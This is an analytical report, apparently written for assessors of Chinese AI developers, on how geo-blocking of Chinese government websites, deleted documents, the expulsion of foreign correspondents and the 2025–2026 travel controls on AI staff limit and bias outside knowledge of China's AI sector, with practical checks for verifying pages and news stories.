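Brussee found no public Chinese law or policy document that mentions geo-blocking. He argues that the central government has expressed concern that aggregated data could reveal state secrets and has let local offices decide how to respond. In 2018, an article on the state secrets administration's website warned that big data blurs the boundary between confidential and public information, and it named open-source investigators such as Bellingcat. In 2022, the State Council, China's cabinet, told offices to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation". In 2024, the CAC and three other bodies issued rules that repeated the concern.

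Inspections give individual officials a reason to act on this worry. The State Council's General Office has inspected government websites every year since 2019, and the results are considered in promotion decisions. A department fails if its website leaks state secrets or causes "serious negative opinion", however well it does otherwise. It also fails if the site too often takes more than 15 seconds to load, but inspectors don't have to test this from abroad. An official therefore risks nothing by blocking foreign visitors, and doing so removes one way the department could fail.

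Control of the servers explains much of the remaining variation. Counties must use the web infrastructure of the government above them, while prefectures can apply to run their own. When Anhui started blocking, many of its cities did too, but some did not. Henan also acts independently in restricting which websites its own residents can reach. A study reported by The Independent found that the province's firewall had at some point blocked about 4 million domains, more than five times as many as the national firewall.

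Some offices seem to be experimenting with blocking access from abroad. The National People's Congress blocked its website in most of the world for three days in May 2024, then reopened it. Jiangxi blocked foreign access to all its provincial sites in early 2025 and had reversed this by November, although five of its cities still blocked it.

Anhui acted a few months after the 2022 instruction, which fits Brussee's argument, but he calls the evidence circumstantial. His theory is also hard to disprove, because if local offices have discretion, it holds whether or not a province blocks access. Memos from a provincial office explaining its decision would settle the matter, but China's disclosure rules exempt them from release.

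### Attacks, bad cables or concealment

Some administrators say they are defending themselves against attacks. One local site in Zhejiang sends foreign visitors to a page stating that their address "was blocked due to a suspected attack". Brussee's team got this message even from connections that had never visited the site before, so the ban was a blanket one. The threat is real, since floods of junk requests can bring a site down, and Russian government sites began blocking foreigners in 2022 for this reason. A 2019 Chinese report attributed more than half of such attacks to Chinese cloud platforms. Brussee infers from it that slightly under half came from abroad, but the remainder could include other machines in China.

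Poor infrastructure is the best explanation for the time-outs. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It entered China without much trouble, went from Huizhou in the south to Beijing and back, continued through Taiyuan to Xi'an, and got lost. Time-outs are most common far from the main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and they tend to affect nearly every site in a prefecture where they occur. Tibet and Xinjiang, where officials have the most to hide, do not have especially many time-outs. China announced six new gateways in 2024, which may help if they have enough capacity.

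A block can also look like a technical fault. Every government site of Shaoyang, a city in Hunan, returned a "502 Bad Gateway" error abroad, which normally means a broken server, but the sites worked in mainland China and Hong Kong. When Brussee sent requests straight to the Chinese servers, the requests failed at once with an error message that pointed to a commercial firewall. He concluded that the city was filtering visitors by location.

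Deliberate concealment best explains a few cases, and Chinese policy documents do show a motive for it. But it does not easily explain why about a third of the sites that block the rest of the world admit visitors from both Hong Kong and Taiwan. A foreign analyst can find a colleague in Hong Kong as easily as an attacker can rent a server there, so whoever set up those blocks probably did not think carefully about keeping out either one. Brussee cites a 2020 study that found US government and military sites similarly blocking visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

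Comparing Brussee's results with the earlier test by MERICS, which found only 26 percent of sites unavailable, can overstate how much access has declined. MERICS tried only the most visited sites, while Brussee tried all of them, including thousands of small local ones that load badly. MERICS also counted only "403" refusals as geo-blocking. On that narrower definition, the share rose from 3 percent to between 5.5 and 7 percent, and the difference in samples could account for some of the increase.

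### The June 2026 reports on ministries

In June 2026 The Epoch Times reported that more national sites had closed to foreigners. Practitioners of the banned Falun Gong movement founded the newspaper, which is fiercely hostile to the Communist Party. It tried the websites of all 26 departments that make up the State Council, and three would not open normally abroad: Civil Affairs, Natural Resources, and Housing and Urban-Rural Development. The website of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, also failed for at least ten testers around the world, though two people in Taiwan could open it.

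The technical details are plausible. The Party School's site returned a "403" code from a Tencent Cloud firewall but loaded through a connection in China, which is consistent with server-side blocking. However, the analysis came from an activist group that helps Chinese people get around censorship, and dissidents supplied the explanations of motive. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026), an English version, relies on the same tests and so does not confirm them. It is also unclear when the blocks began. A reporter for the newspaper could still read the Civil Affairs site in April 2024, which leaves a gap of more than two years in which that block could have started.

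The paper's tests included the websites of the ministries of industry and science and the national planning commission, and it does not list any of them as blocked. For AI, that result matters more than the failure of three other sites to open. Of those three, the Ministry of Natural Resources site matters most to an assessor, because land records can help locate a data centre.

The CAC was not among the 26, and Brussee gives no separate result for it. He does cite a page on the CAC's site that he last opened on 25 November 2025. Foreign services were still summarising the CAC's registration notices in May 2026, though some of these services may have staff in China. Information from the notices was therefore still reaching readers abroad, whether or not all of them could load the notices themselves.

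### Deleted documents

In July 2023, MERICS retested 3,863 links to documents that party and state bodies had published in 2021. Only 78 percent still worked. Most of the others failed because the site had become inaccessible or its owners had redesigned it without moving the old pages. In about 2 percent of all cases, the site worked as before and only the document was gone, so active removal accounted for roughly one in eleven of the lost links. MERICS didn't check whether copies survived elsewhere.

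Officials remove some documents for routine reasons. The central government instructs them to clear out expired plans, so a five-year plan for AI may disappear simply because its five years are up. Other removals are plainly political. After foreign researchers used population figures from Xinjiang as evidence of human rights abuses, the local governments of Hotan, Hami and Tacheng took down reports containing those figures, then reposted the reports without the sensitive parts. Even if a link still works, the text may have been changed.

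Such gaps can distort trends. Brussee warns in *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* that researchers may mistake a change in what officials publish for a change in what they do. If a province announced forty AI subsidies in 2019 and fifteen in 2024, it may have cut its support or just announced less of it. Counting gaps in serial numbers, as MERICS did for the State Council, can help researchers tell which.

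### Diagnosing a dead page

The error message is the best first clue.

| What the browser shows | Likely cause | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "404 Not Found", while the rest of the site works | The document moved or someone deleted it | The same error inside China |
| "403 Forbidden", or a notice about a blacklist | A block on foreign addresses | The page loads from mainland test points |
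| "Server not found" | DNS blocking, or a closed site | Mainland test points find the address |
| A long wait, then nothing | A slow route, which may hide a block | It sometimes loads at other hours or from Hong Kong |
| "502 Bad Gateway" | A broken server, or a disguised block | Whether it also fails in China |
| "412 Precondition Failed" | The site suspects a robot | It opens by hand in an ordinary browser |

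The checks take a few minutes, apart from the waiting:

1. Write down the address, the time, the place and the error. Then open the home page and another document on the same site, to see whether the fault affects one page or all of them.

2. Put the address into a public speed tester with measuring points in China. 17CE (2025), for instance, tested a government site in Dalian from 168 points, most of them on the mainland. The site took 15 seconds to respond to a point in Taiwan, which might look like a barrier against outsiders, but it also took 10 seconds for one in Nanjing. The figure for all points together was just under a second, so one slow result proves little. Testers like this may publish their results, so don't enter an address that would reveal a sensitive inquiry.

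3. Compare at least two places abroad, with Hong Kong or Taiwan as one of them. Public records from volunteers can help, but they need care. OONI (2022), a project that measures internet censorship, recorded signs that something was blocking Xinjiang's government site on a Czech network, and warned that this could be a false alarm. The page could not show whether the fault lay in Czechia or in Xinjiang.

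4. Try again the next day and a week later. Maintenance usually ends, and so did the three-day block at the National People's Congress.

5. Look up the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages. If the document is there, it once existed. If later captures show only a refusal, their dates show roughly when the block began, which is how Brussee dated Anhui's.

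An assessor should describe a missing document as deleted only if the site works inside China, neighbouring documents load, and a search of the site for the document's exact title finds nothing. Even then, "removed" is safer than "censored".

### Lawful ways to get the document

Chinese offices often republish one another's documents, so the first remedy is to look for a second copy. For example, five bodies led by the central bank issued a January 2020 notice on bank lending. The central bank published it on its website, the central government's portal republished it with its document number, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization saved the portal's page as a file. Searching for the document number finds such copies faster than searching for a long title. Looking for a second copy also works for AI subsidies, which a city's science bureau, its finance bureau and the district where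 the company is based may all announce.

Translators sometimes preserve the original as well. CSET's English translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Standardization Administration of China's national standard on basic safety for generative AI services, includes the official link and a permanent archived copy. It notes that the standards body issued the text on 25 April 2025 and uploaded it on 30 June. Someone looking for it in May might have mistaken the delay for a decision to withhold it.

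Several other sources can substitute for the registration lists. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) confirms that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are registered. Providers must also disclose their registration details publicly, so a product's own page may show its number. Local governments publish summaries, but these need checking. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) lists 147 registered applications in the city, along with 30 percent of the country's registered models and 35 percent of models and applications combined. But 147 applications would be 34 percent of the CAC's year-end total, and a combined share can't be higher than both of its parts. The city probably used an older national total.

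The Wayback Machine accesses Chinese sites from outside China, so once a site blocks foreign visitors, the archive mostly records that access was refused. An assessor who relies on a tender notice should therefore save it on the day of reading, along with any attachments, which often contain the technical requirements. Copies from unknown sources need more care now that convincing fakes are easy to make. Messingschlager argues that the burden has shifted from finding material to verifying where it came from. For an official notice, this means checking its number, date and issuing office against a later document that cites it.

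A virtual private network (VPN) with an exit in China would open many blocked pages, but disguising one's location carries legal risk, and the services that still offer such exits may not be secure. A colleague in Hong Kong or Taiwan can open some of the same pages with an ordinary browser.

Colleagues on the mainland can open nearly all of these websites, but sending pages abroad may be risky for them. China Digital Times has compiled a timeline of universities, hospitals and government departments tightening controls on VPN use since September 2026, with measures ranging from legal warnings to buying equipment that identifies users by name. A professor in Hefei can read Anhui's subsidy list without a VPN, but may need one to upload it to a foreign file-sharing service. If a page is important enough to request, it is safer to agree first on a channel that is legal where the professor is,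 and to request only a page that any resident of Hefei could read.

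## Using the foreign press: fewer correspondents and managed access

Assessors can learn from an official notice how much electricity a data centre is allowed to use, but someone has to visit to find out whether its machines are running. Foreign correspondents who live in China are among the few people who can do that and publish what they see. Their numbers have fallen since 2020, most sharply at American newspapers, and officials and companies choose much of what correspondents see of Chinese technology.

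### What a resident correspondent can find out

One correspondent told The Wire China, a news site that covers China's economy, about nearly publishing a piece on how China was winning the Iran war. The correspondent then visited Guangdong, a manufacturing province, and saw how much people there were struggling with higher costs. A reporter outside China could make a similar mistake about AI, such as taking a run of company announcements about Chinese chips as proof that engineers no longer have trouble with them.

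Resident correspondents can also reach people who would never put anything in writing. Perlez told Czin and Hass about a 2017 trip to Dandong, on the North Korean border, where six cars of security men met her at the airport. She sat in a coffee shop while her Chinese colleague, Yu Fan, had lunch across the way with a woman in the textile trade. The woman told him she took $100,000 in cash to Pyongyang by train every month. No registry would record such payments, or a sale of smuggled chips. The story also depended on Yu. The New York Times then had eight correspondents and eight Chinese researchers in China.

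Much good reporting on China can be done from outside the country. Perlez praised a colleague's work on China's nuclear weapons, which used open sources and which she said nobody could do inside the country. One news organisation fitted a Shanghai delivery worker with a camera to follow her day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The President's Inbox Recap*. A reporter in London can read an AI developer's papers, look up its shareholders and try its models as well as one in Beijing can. Reporters in China are better placed to learn physical facts, such as whether a server hall is half empty, and to hear what people will say only to someone they have met.

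### The expulsions of 2020 and the exchange of 2022

In early 2020 China expelled three Wall Street Journal reporters over the headline of an opinion article that none of them had written or edited. In March the Trump administration cut the number of Chinese citizens who could work in the United States for five state-controlled news organisations from 160 to 100. American officials said the cut was a response to China's treatment of foreign reporters, and they also suspected some Chinese journalists of intelligence work. China then gave American journalists at the Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post ten days to hand in their press credentials if these were about to expire (ChinaFile, *When China Reporters Can't Report from China*, 2020). About a dozen journalists, roughly half of the three papers' staff in China, had to leave.

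In May the United States limited Chinese journalists to 90-day stays. The Department of Homeland Security's *Period of Admission and Extensions of Stay* (2020) stated the aim as "greater reciprocity". Perlez has no doubt that some of the Chinese journalists wrote notes for the MSS, but she would have let the journalists stay in the United States, where Americans could read their work. She thinks it was obvious that China would retaliate.

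The Biden administration eased the 90-day limit and wanted a lasting arrangement, modelled on one with the Soviet Union. Each side would issue one visa for each one it received, in order of application, so neither government could favour particular reporters. A former American official told The Wire China that stalling by both sides reduced this to a single exchange of nine visas each in 2022. The administration had also approached Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand about joining, without result.

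According to The Wire China, American outlets have received no resident visas since then. That may be slightly overstated, because *Media Freedoms Report 2023* (2024), a survey by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China (FCCC), reports that one American outlet gained accreditation in 2023 to replace a journalist who had left. Either way, American bureaus can rarely replace journalists who leave. China is not responsible for all of the decline. The Washington Post has had no reporter in the country since 2022, and in February 2026 it laid off its remaining China correspondents, who were based elsewhere.

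### Short visas in place of long ones

A resident correspondent needs China's J-1 visa, which normally lasts a year and can be renewed. The J-2 is for short assignments and lasts a few weeks or months. China's foreign ministry has recently been giving J-2 visas to journalists who are moving there to work. A BBC reporter spent six months on a J-2 before she got a J-1, a Guardian correspondent was on her second J-2 in a row in May 2026, and the new bureau chief of the Associated Press (AP) received a J-2 in January.

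J-2 visas usually allow a single entry, so a trip home can end the posting, and holders have trouble renting a flat or opening a bank account. The visas also give officials more chances to refuse a reporter. Ian Johnson, an American correspondent expelled from China in 2020 who has applied for several J-2 visas, says officials who dislike a reporter will suggest the newsroom send another one. Officials have used short credentials this way before. In 2020, at least 13 correspondents received press cards valid for six months or less, according to *Foreign journalists in China see 'rapid decline in media freedom'*, on the Philippine site Inquirer.net.

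For an assessor, the main problem is that reporters have less time in China to develop sources. It can take years to get to know people who will talk about an AI developer's troubles, and a reporter who may have to leave in eight weeks is more likely to cover what is easy to reach.

### Vivian Wang's expulsion

In February 2026 China expelled Vivian Wang, one of the last two New York Times correspondents in the country. Two months earlier Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had spoken by video at DealBook, a Times conference in New York. Wang had no part in the event, according to the newspaper's own report, *Taiwan criticizes China over expulsion of Times reporter* (Pierson). The Times went public only after weeks of talks about her return, and an article on Newswav says Chinese officials had agreed to no more than a seven-day visa for Wang and other Times journalists.

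*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 1, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives the Chinese government's account. Lin accused the Times of giving Taiwan's authorities a platform for separatism and of calling Taiwan a country. He also accused Wang of "deceiving people into unknowingly taking interviews", which he said broke China's regulations on foreign journalists, and said the authorities had revoked her residence permit according to law. He didn't identify any interview or interviewee, so outsiders can't check the deception charge.

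The Taiwan Security Monitor records that the ministry had objected to the DealBook event on 5 December 2025. Four people told The Wire China that China also denied visas to new reporters from Agence France-Presse (AFP) after the agency interviewed Lai in March. That makes Taiwan a convincing trigger, but probably not the whole reason. Pierson writes that officials had complained about Wang's reporting for months, and two people familiar with the case told The Wire China that the conference was likely a pretext. None of these accounts mentions AI, but a newspaper that loses half of its China staff over an event in New York also loses half of its capacity to report on DeepSeek from China.

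### The American response

On 29 May the United States revoked the visa of a reporter for China's state agency Xinhua. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Xinhua reporter’s visa revoked in retaliation for NY Times reporter’s expulsion* (2026) quotes no accusation against that reporter personally. In July the Department of Homeland Security announced that most foreign journalists, who could previously stay in the United States for years, would get 240 days, and that Chinese journalists would get 90. It said fixed periods would let it vet them better. *China warns of reciprocal countermeasures after U.S. shortens foreign journalist visas* (Tang, 2026) reports that stays can be extended and that press-freedom groups condemned the change. It took effect on 15 September, according to the National Law Review, so a foreign correspondent in Washington now gets a shorter first stay than a J-1 holder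 in Beijing. The 90-day limit applies to anyone with a mainland Chinese passport.

China says the new rule breaks a three-point consensus that the two governments reached in 2021, and it has reserved the right to respond in kind, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026). China was already complaining about reciprocity before the rule. *US urged to respect Chinese reporters' rights, per agreement* (Zhang, 2026) quotes spokeswoman Mao Ning as saying that Washington rarely approves short reporting trips by Chinese journalists and delays renewals until some of them have to go home. She also said China had given American journalists visas and other help. Her claim about visas could be true even though almost no American outlet has received a J-1, if she was counting J-2 visas and reporters who travel with an American president.

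### How many foreign journalists are left?

Published figures range from 20 to well over 100, mostly because they count different people.

| Figure | Whom it covers | Date | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | American journalists, from the Council on Foreign Relations | Undated, before Wang left | Every other nationality |
| About 30 | Western journalists, by Perlez's estimate | September 2026 | Asian and Russian outlets, and several Western ones |
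| 89 | Correspondents who answered the FCCC's survey | February and March 2026 | Everyone who didn't answer |
| 157 | The FCCC's correspondent members | Early 2024 | Non-members |

Perlez built her estimate from one correspondent each at the Times and the Journal, five to seven each at Bloomberg and Reuters, about five each at The Economist and the Financial Times, and a few at European papers. That adds up to roughly 30 without the AP, AFP, the BBC or The Guardian, so the true Western total is almost certainly higher. The summary above the published interview misquotes her Western figure as a little more than 30 "foreign correspondents", which would exclude most of the people who answered the club's survey. Neither Perlez's count nor the American one would include TV Asahi, the Japanese broadcaster whose question prompted the ministry's account of the Wang case.

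The club's 2026 summary gives no membership total, but earlier surveys allow a rough estimate. In December 2017, 117 of 218 correspondent members responded, according to the FCCC's *Access Denied* (2018). For the 2021 survey, 127 of 192 responded, according to Axios' *Foreign journalists in China face increasing intimidation* (2022). For 2023, 101 of 157 did. These response rates range from 54 to 66 percent. If the 2026 rate was in the same range, the 89 respondents represent a membership of about 135 to 165.

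Some foreign journalists in China don't belong to the FCCC. When the club first surveyed non-members, they sent 42 of the 162 replies (FCCC 2014). J-2 visa applicants also usually live abroad and so aren't members, according to a later FCCC visa survey. The number of foreign journalists in China is therefore more plausibly two hundred than thirty, but this is only a guess.

Membership fell by 28 percent between the end of 2017 and early 2024. Over a slightly longer period, the Times went from eight correspondents to one. China has lost a substantial part of its foreign press, but the near-disappearance American commentators describe applies mostly to three American newspapers.

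### The correspondents' club survey

The FCCC's *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026) is the best recent evidence on working conditions. It found that:

- 94 percent of respondents said conditions usually or almost always fall short of international standards;
- 64 percent said police or other officials had obstructed their reporting;
- 77 percent had sources decline an interview because they were not permitted to speak to foreign media;
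- 40 percent said their Chinese staff had experienced harassment or intimidation.

Almost a third also said that sources had faced questioning or other repercussions after talking to them.

The respondents chose to take part, and journalists who have had trouble may be more likely to answer than those who haven't, although fear of exposure could also deter them. The summary doesn't break the answers down by country, so it doesn't show whether Japanese or Brazilian reporters have the same experience as Americans. The survey also leaves out people whom China expelled or refused a visa, which makes the results look better than they otherwise would.

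The 94 percent figure is the least informative. It measures members' opinions against standards that the summary doesn't define, and it has hardly changed. It was 99 percent for both 2021 and 2023, even though most members said that conditions had improved in 2023. Reports of obstruction vary more. The FCCC's *Media Freedoms Report 2024* (2025) shows that they fell from 62 percent for 2021 to 42 percent for 2024. They then rose to 64 percent. Chance alone probably doesn't explain so large a rise, but the 2024 question seems to have covered only reporting trips, so the two figures may not be comparable.

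The 77 percent is the most useful number for someone studying AI developers, but it is the share of journalists who met at least one such refusal, not the share of Chinese sources who refuse. It also can't be compared directly with the 86 percent for 2024, which covered interviews that sources declined or cancelled for any reason. The club's report on 2023 found the biggest change among academics, think-tank staff and analysts, who now often decline, ask for anonymity or don't reply. Reporters would normally call these people for an independent opinion of a new model. Some of their caution may be out of proportion to the danger. Perlez quoted a friend who thought much of the fear of surveillance was "atmosphere".

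Many incidents never become public. In April 2026 the FCCC (2026) denounced a series of detentions, visa revocations and threats to interviewees since February, and said many of those affected were keeping quiet for fear of worse consequences. The Times said nothing publicly about Wang for about three months.

### Technology as a sensitive subject and a favourite one

Almost half of the respondents in 2026 said that new topics had become more sensitive over the past year, including emerging technologies, the economy, demographics and trade. The report on 2024 had already listed technology policy and electric vehicles. Yet technology is also the subject that China most readily shows to foreigners. Perlez calls the factory tours the "shiny bauble beat", and she has found that China also invites British and American television journalists on short trips to see the same industries.

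Outlets that write mainly about business also get in more easily. The Financial Times has had little difficulty with J-1 visas and has five reporters in three Chinese cities. Sarah Beran, formerly the second-ranking diplomat at the US embassy in Beijing, told The Wire China that Chinese officials think corporate reporting matters for the investment climate. She said they are less interested in outlets that report on human rights, stability or the leadership.

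Beran added that it had become harder to persuade her Chinese counterparts that correspondents are needed at all, because they now see influencers as a way to get information out about the country. Semafor's *Expulsion of NYT reporter shows China’s dual-track visa strategy* (2026) contrasts the shortage of journalists' visas with visa-free entry for tourists and for influencers who praise Chinese trains and drone deliveries. Xinhua's *China decides to extend visa-free policy for 49 countries* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry has since extended visa-free entry for those countries to the end of 2028, partly to make personal exchange easier. A French newspaper still has to ask the ministry before it can post someone to Beijing, whereas a video-maker from Paris can plan a trip to a robot factory in a week.

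The survey and the factory tours are compatible because officials are glad to show a finished product, but are more sensitive when a reporter arrives uninvited or asks where the chips came from, which ministries are customers, or why a project failed. Even an invitation can involve security checks. A well-known phone maker asked one financial journalist for a passport so that state security could clear the visit. It is also unclear which subjects are sensitive. The club's summary doesn't specify whether "emerging technologies" meant AI, chips or something else, and sources have to guess what the Counter-Espionage Law prohibits.

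### How this biases coverage of AI

Foreign coverage will tend to contain too many demonstrations and too few failures. A company can easily show a visitor a humanoid robot, and it chooses the robot, the task and the day. A tour won't reveal whether the developer tested its chatbot for help with weapons, or how many of its servers are idle. Readers of many reports based on these tours may conclude that Chinese firms use AI everywhere and that it works. Perlez says foreign coverage misses what ordinary people think, including about a life dominated by AI. Their views would be a useful check on the companies' claims.

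Another bias works against the developers. American officials, rival companies and think tanks talk freely to reporters, while Chinese engineers and professors often can't. Reporters may therefore describe an accusation against a Chinese developer in detail, then note that the company did not comment. This silence is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent company might also decide that speaking to foreign media isn't worth the trouble.

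Czin complains that stories about China tend to show it either overtaking the United States or about to collapse. Both biases contribute to this pattern, and they don't cancel out, because one exaggerates what the developers can do and the other makes their conduct look worse. Together they make the companies seem unusually capable and sinister.

Officials like to admit the business press, but its reporters still cover subjects that officials would not choose to show them. Bloomberg, which has one of the larger foreign bureaus, reported the travel curbs on leading AI staff in May 2026. Its reporters are also among the few who can compare what a company shows them with what its former employees say. The bias in coverage comes more from which outlets have reporters in the country than from what those reporters write.

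### Reading a news story about a Chinese developer

Suppose a newspaper reports that a developer now trains its models entirely on Chinese chips. The checks below take about 15 minutes.

1. **Find out where the reporter was.** Look at the place name at the start and the credits at the end. Tang's article on American visas, for example, carries a Washington dateline, and its last line credits one colleague in Washington and another in Beijing. Distance matters little if the chip story rests on a technical paper. If it describes a server hall, somebody should have been inside it.

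2. **Ask who arranged the access.** Phrases such as "on a visit organised by" are easy to skip. If the company led the tour, the report supports only what a visitor could see, perhaps that racks of Huawei's Ascend chips were in the room that day. It can't show that the model came out of those racks. A writer who mentions a refused request or a closed door is giving useful information. Readers know about the Alibaba meeting that Kai-Fu Lee closed to two of his guests because one of them, Michael Isikoff, wrote a column about the trip.

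3. **Count the sources, and ask how each could know.** "People familiar with the matter" may mean two engineers who did the work or two investors who heard about it over dinner. Consider motives as well. A chip salesman gains if the story is true, and an American official may want it to be false, or to be true, depending on which export rule is under discussion. Anonymity alone is no reason to discard a source in China, where speaking openly could bring a visit from the police. But a story with one anonymous source and no document should stay in the notes as a lead.

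4. **Look for the original report.** Search for the most specific detail, such as a number or an odd phrase, and sort the results by date. Outlets that repeat a report without checking it add almost nothing to its probability.

5. **Check one part of it yourself.** A developer that has abandoned Nvidia chips should also stop advertising for engineers to tune them. If its vacancies still ask for that skill, either the story or the word "entirely" is probably wrong.

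Coverage of Wang's expulsion is a good way to practice step 4. The Wire China first reported the expulsion in early May 2026, citing six people. *China expelled NYTimes journalist after Taiwan president spoke at DealBook summit* (Roush, 2026) repeated the report and fully credited The Wire China. The Times confirmed the expulsion at the end of the month. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan condemns China over expulsion of NYT reporter after Lai interview* (2026) and DPA's *Beijing criticizes The New York Times following journalist's expulsion* (2026) then added reactions from Taipei and Beijing, but relied on the Times or other agencies for the expulsion itself. The San Juan Daily Star, a newspaper in Puerto Rico, put its own name above an article that a Times reporter had written.

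A search therefore brings up half a dozen outlets but only two original accounts, from The Wire China and the Times, and even these may overlap if some of the six people worked for the newspaper. The ministry confirmed the central fact here but disputed the reason. Stories about AI developers seldom get such confirmation, so if ten headlines trace back to one original account, an assessor should record one report, with its date and the number of people it cites.

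## Meeting the people: research travel and exit controls on AI staff

Assessors can ask follow-up questions when they meet an engineer in person, which they can't do with a newspaper's anonymous source. Meeting in person requires either the assessor to enter China or the engineer to leave it. Since the pandemic, China has made short visits by foreigners easier but foreign trips harder for some of its leading AI staff.

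### Students and scholars going in

American universities sent 11,639 students to China in the 2018–19 academic year, according to Open Doors, the annual count by the Institute of International Education. The number fell to 211 in 2021–22, when China's borders were almost closed, and reached only 469 a year later, though it has grown since. Open Doors counts students who earn credit at an American university, so it misses those who enrol directly in China.

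This loss will affect assessments of AI developers for years, because former exchange students often become the analysts who can read a Chinese tender and know someone to ask about it. Z.ai began at Tsinghua University, and an American who studied computer science there in 2018 may well have classmates at the company.

Researchers faced obstacles in China before the pandemic too. For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020), Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 people who study the country. About 9 percent said the authorities had invited them to "take tea", a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years. Some 5 percent reported trouble getting a visa, and 26 percent of those who worked in archives said archivists had refused them access. The survey predates the 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a description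 of conditions in 2026. For research on AI, refused interviews matter more than closed archives. The foreign correspondents' club found that Chinese academics and think-tank staff now often turn reporters down, and visiting scholars will probably meet some of the same caution.

American policy creates some of the obstacles to research travel. President Trump ended the Fulbright exchange programme with mainland China and Hong Kong in July 2020. In November 2024 the governor of Texas barred state employees, including public university staff, from travelling to China for work. But the same month, the State Department relaxed its travel advice for mainland China from "reconsider travel" to "exercise increased caution", while still warning of exit bans.

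China has also made short visits easier. Most EU citizens can enter without a visa, and since December 2024 Americans on their way to a third country have been able to stay visa-free for up to ten days. That is long enough for a conference and a few dinners. Visa-free entry doesn't cover study, paid work or reporting, and it is unclear whether it covers a week of research interviews.

The grey area became riskier on 15 September 2026, when new State Council rules on entry and exit took effect. The official Chinese text requires travellers to state their purpose truthfully and lets officers ask for documents and electronic data to check it. A foreigner who makes a false statement in a visa application or at the border can face an entry ban of one to five years. A scholar who gives tourism as the purpose of a trip and then spends it interviewing engineers risks such a ban.

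Chinese hosts also face legal risk, because anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. For a false letter, an individual can be fined 5,000 to 10,000 yuan and an organisation up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). If the purpose of a visit is to ask about safety testing, the letter should say so, even if this makes the host less willing to sign.

The rules also require border officers to enforce entry bans on foreigners on China's sanctions lists. In 2021, China sanctioned MERICS, whose tests of government websites appear above. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a law firm's guide for multinational companies, groups people on these lists with those who face bans of one to five years, but the official text sets no term for their bans. GRICI, a Japanese think tank on China, sees a growing overlap between ordinary commercial activity and national-security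 enforcement, and thinks this affects Japanese researchers as well as firms.

### How the controls on AI staff grew

Of the measures below, only the September regulation exists as a published legal text.

| Date | Measure | Who | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Wall Street Journal |
| March 2025 | Employees hand in their passports | Some DeepSeek staff | Press reports |
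| March 2026 | Exit ban | Two founders of Manus | Press reports |
| Reported 26 May 2026 | Official approval before foreign trips | Some founders, researchers and executives at private firms | Bloomberg, anonymous sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking export and technology rules | Any Chinese citizen who breaks them | Published regulation |
| Reported 28 September 2026 | Official approval before relatives' trips | Some spouses and children | Bloomberg, anonymous sources |

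The March 2025 advice stopped short of a ban. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials gave it because they feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The last fear has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request.

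DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports shortly after the company's R1 model made it famous. A May 2026 article in The Next Web mistakenly dates this to "earlier this year"; R1 came out in January 2025. Staff were told this was because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. It was often unclear whether the company or the government had made the rule.

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work to get approval before travelling abroad if the agencies consider them strategically important. CryptoRank's *Top Chinese AI talent face new overseas travel restrictions* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg story, adds that some of these people previously had to report their trips but often didn't need permission. Such controls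 have applied for years to university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies, but applying them to staff at private companies was new, or at least newly reported.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that some executives in AI and chips now needed approval for even short trips by their spouses and children. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, relays that this was not a general ban on travel and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list. Many headlines omitted both points. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the family rule. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

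The motive for including families isn't hard to guess. An engineer whose husband and daughter are in Hangzhou is more likely to fly home.

### How good is the evidence?

Nearly all the coverage of the approval rule goes back to a Bloomberg report, *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, which The Edge Singapore also ran and most other outlets summarised. According to Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

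Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) gives a second account, from an executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company. He said that he and colleagues with access to secrets had been under travel restrictions for several years, and that even trips to Hong Kong needed strict approval. He said his wife and children could still travel, and his children could apply to study abroad. The executive is also anonymous, and he works in chips, where controls may have come earlier. But his account makes it more likely that approval rules exist, and suggests they are older than the May report implied. It is consistent with the September report only if the family rule is applied selectively, as Bloomberg's sources said.

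His account also points to a possible legal basis. China's State Secrets Law has long required people with access to state secrets to get approval before they leave the country. If officials or employers have put more AI engineers in that category, they could require them to get approval without a new law. This would match the reason DeepSeek staff reportedly heard, but no official has confirmed it.

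The evidence that every affected engineer has lost a passport is weaker. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, describes passport surrender as the pattern across the industry. Other summaries of the same story mention travel approvals, and refer to passports only when discussing state-owned companies. An assessor should record passport surrender as reported for DeepSeek and doubtful elsewhere.

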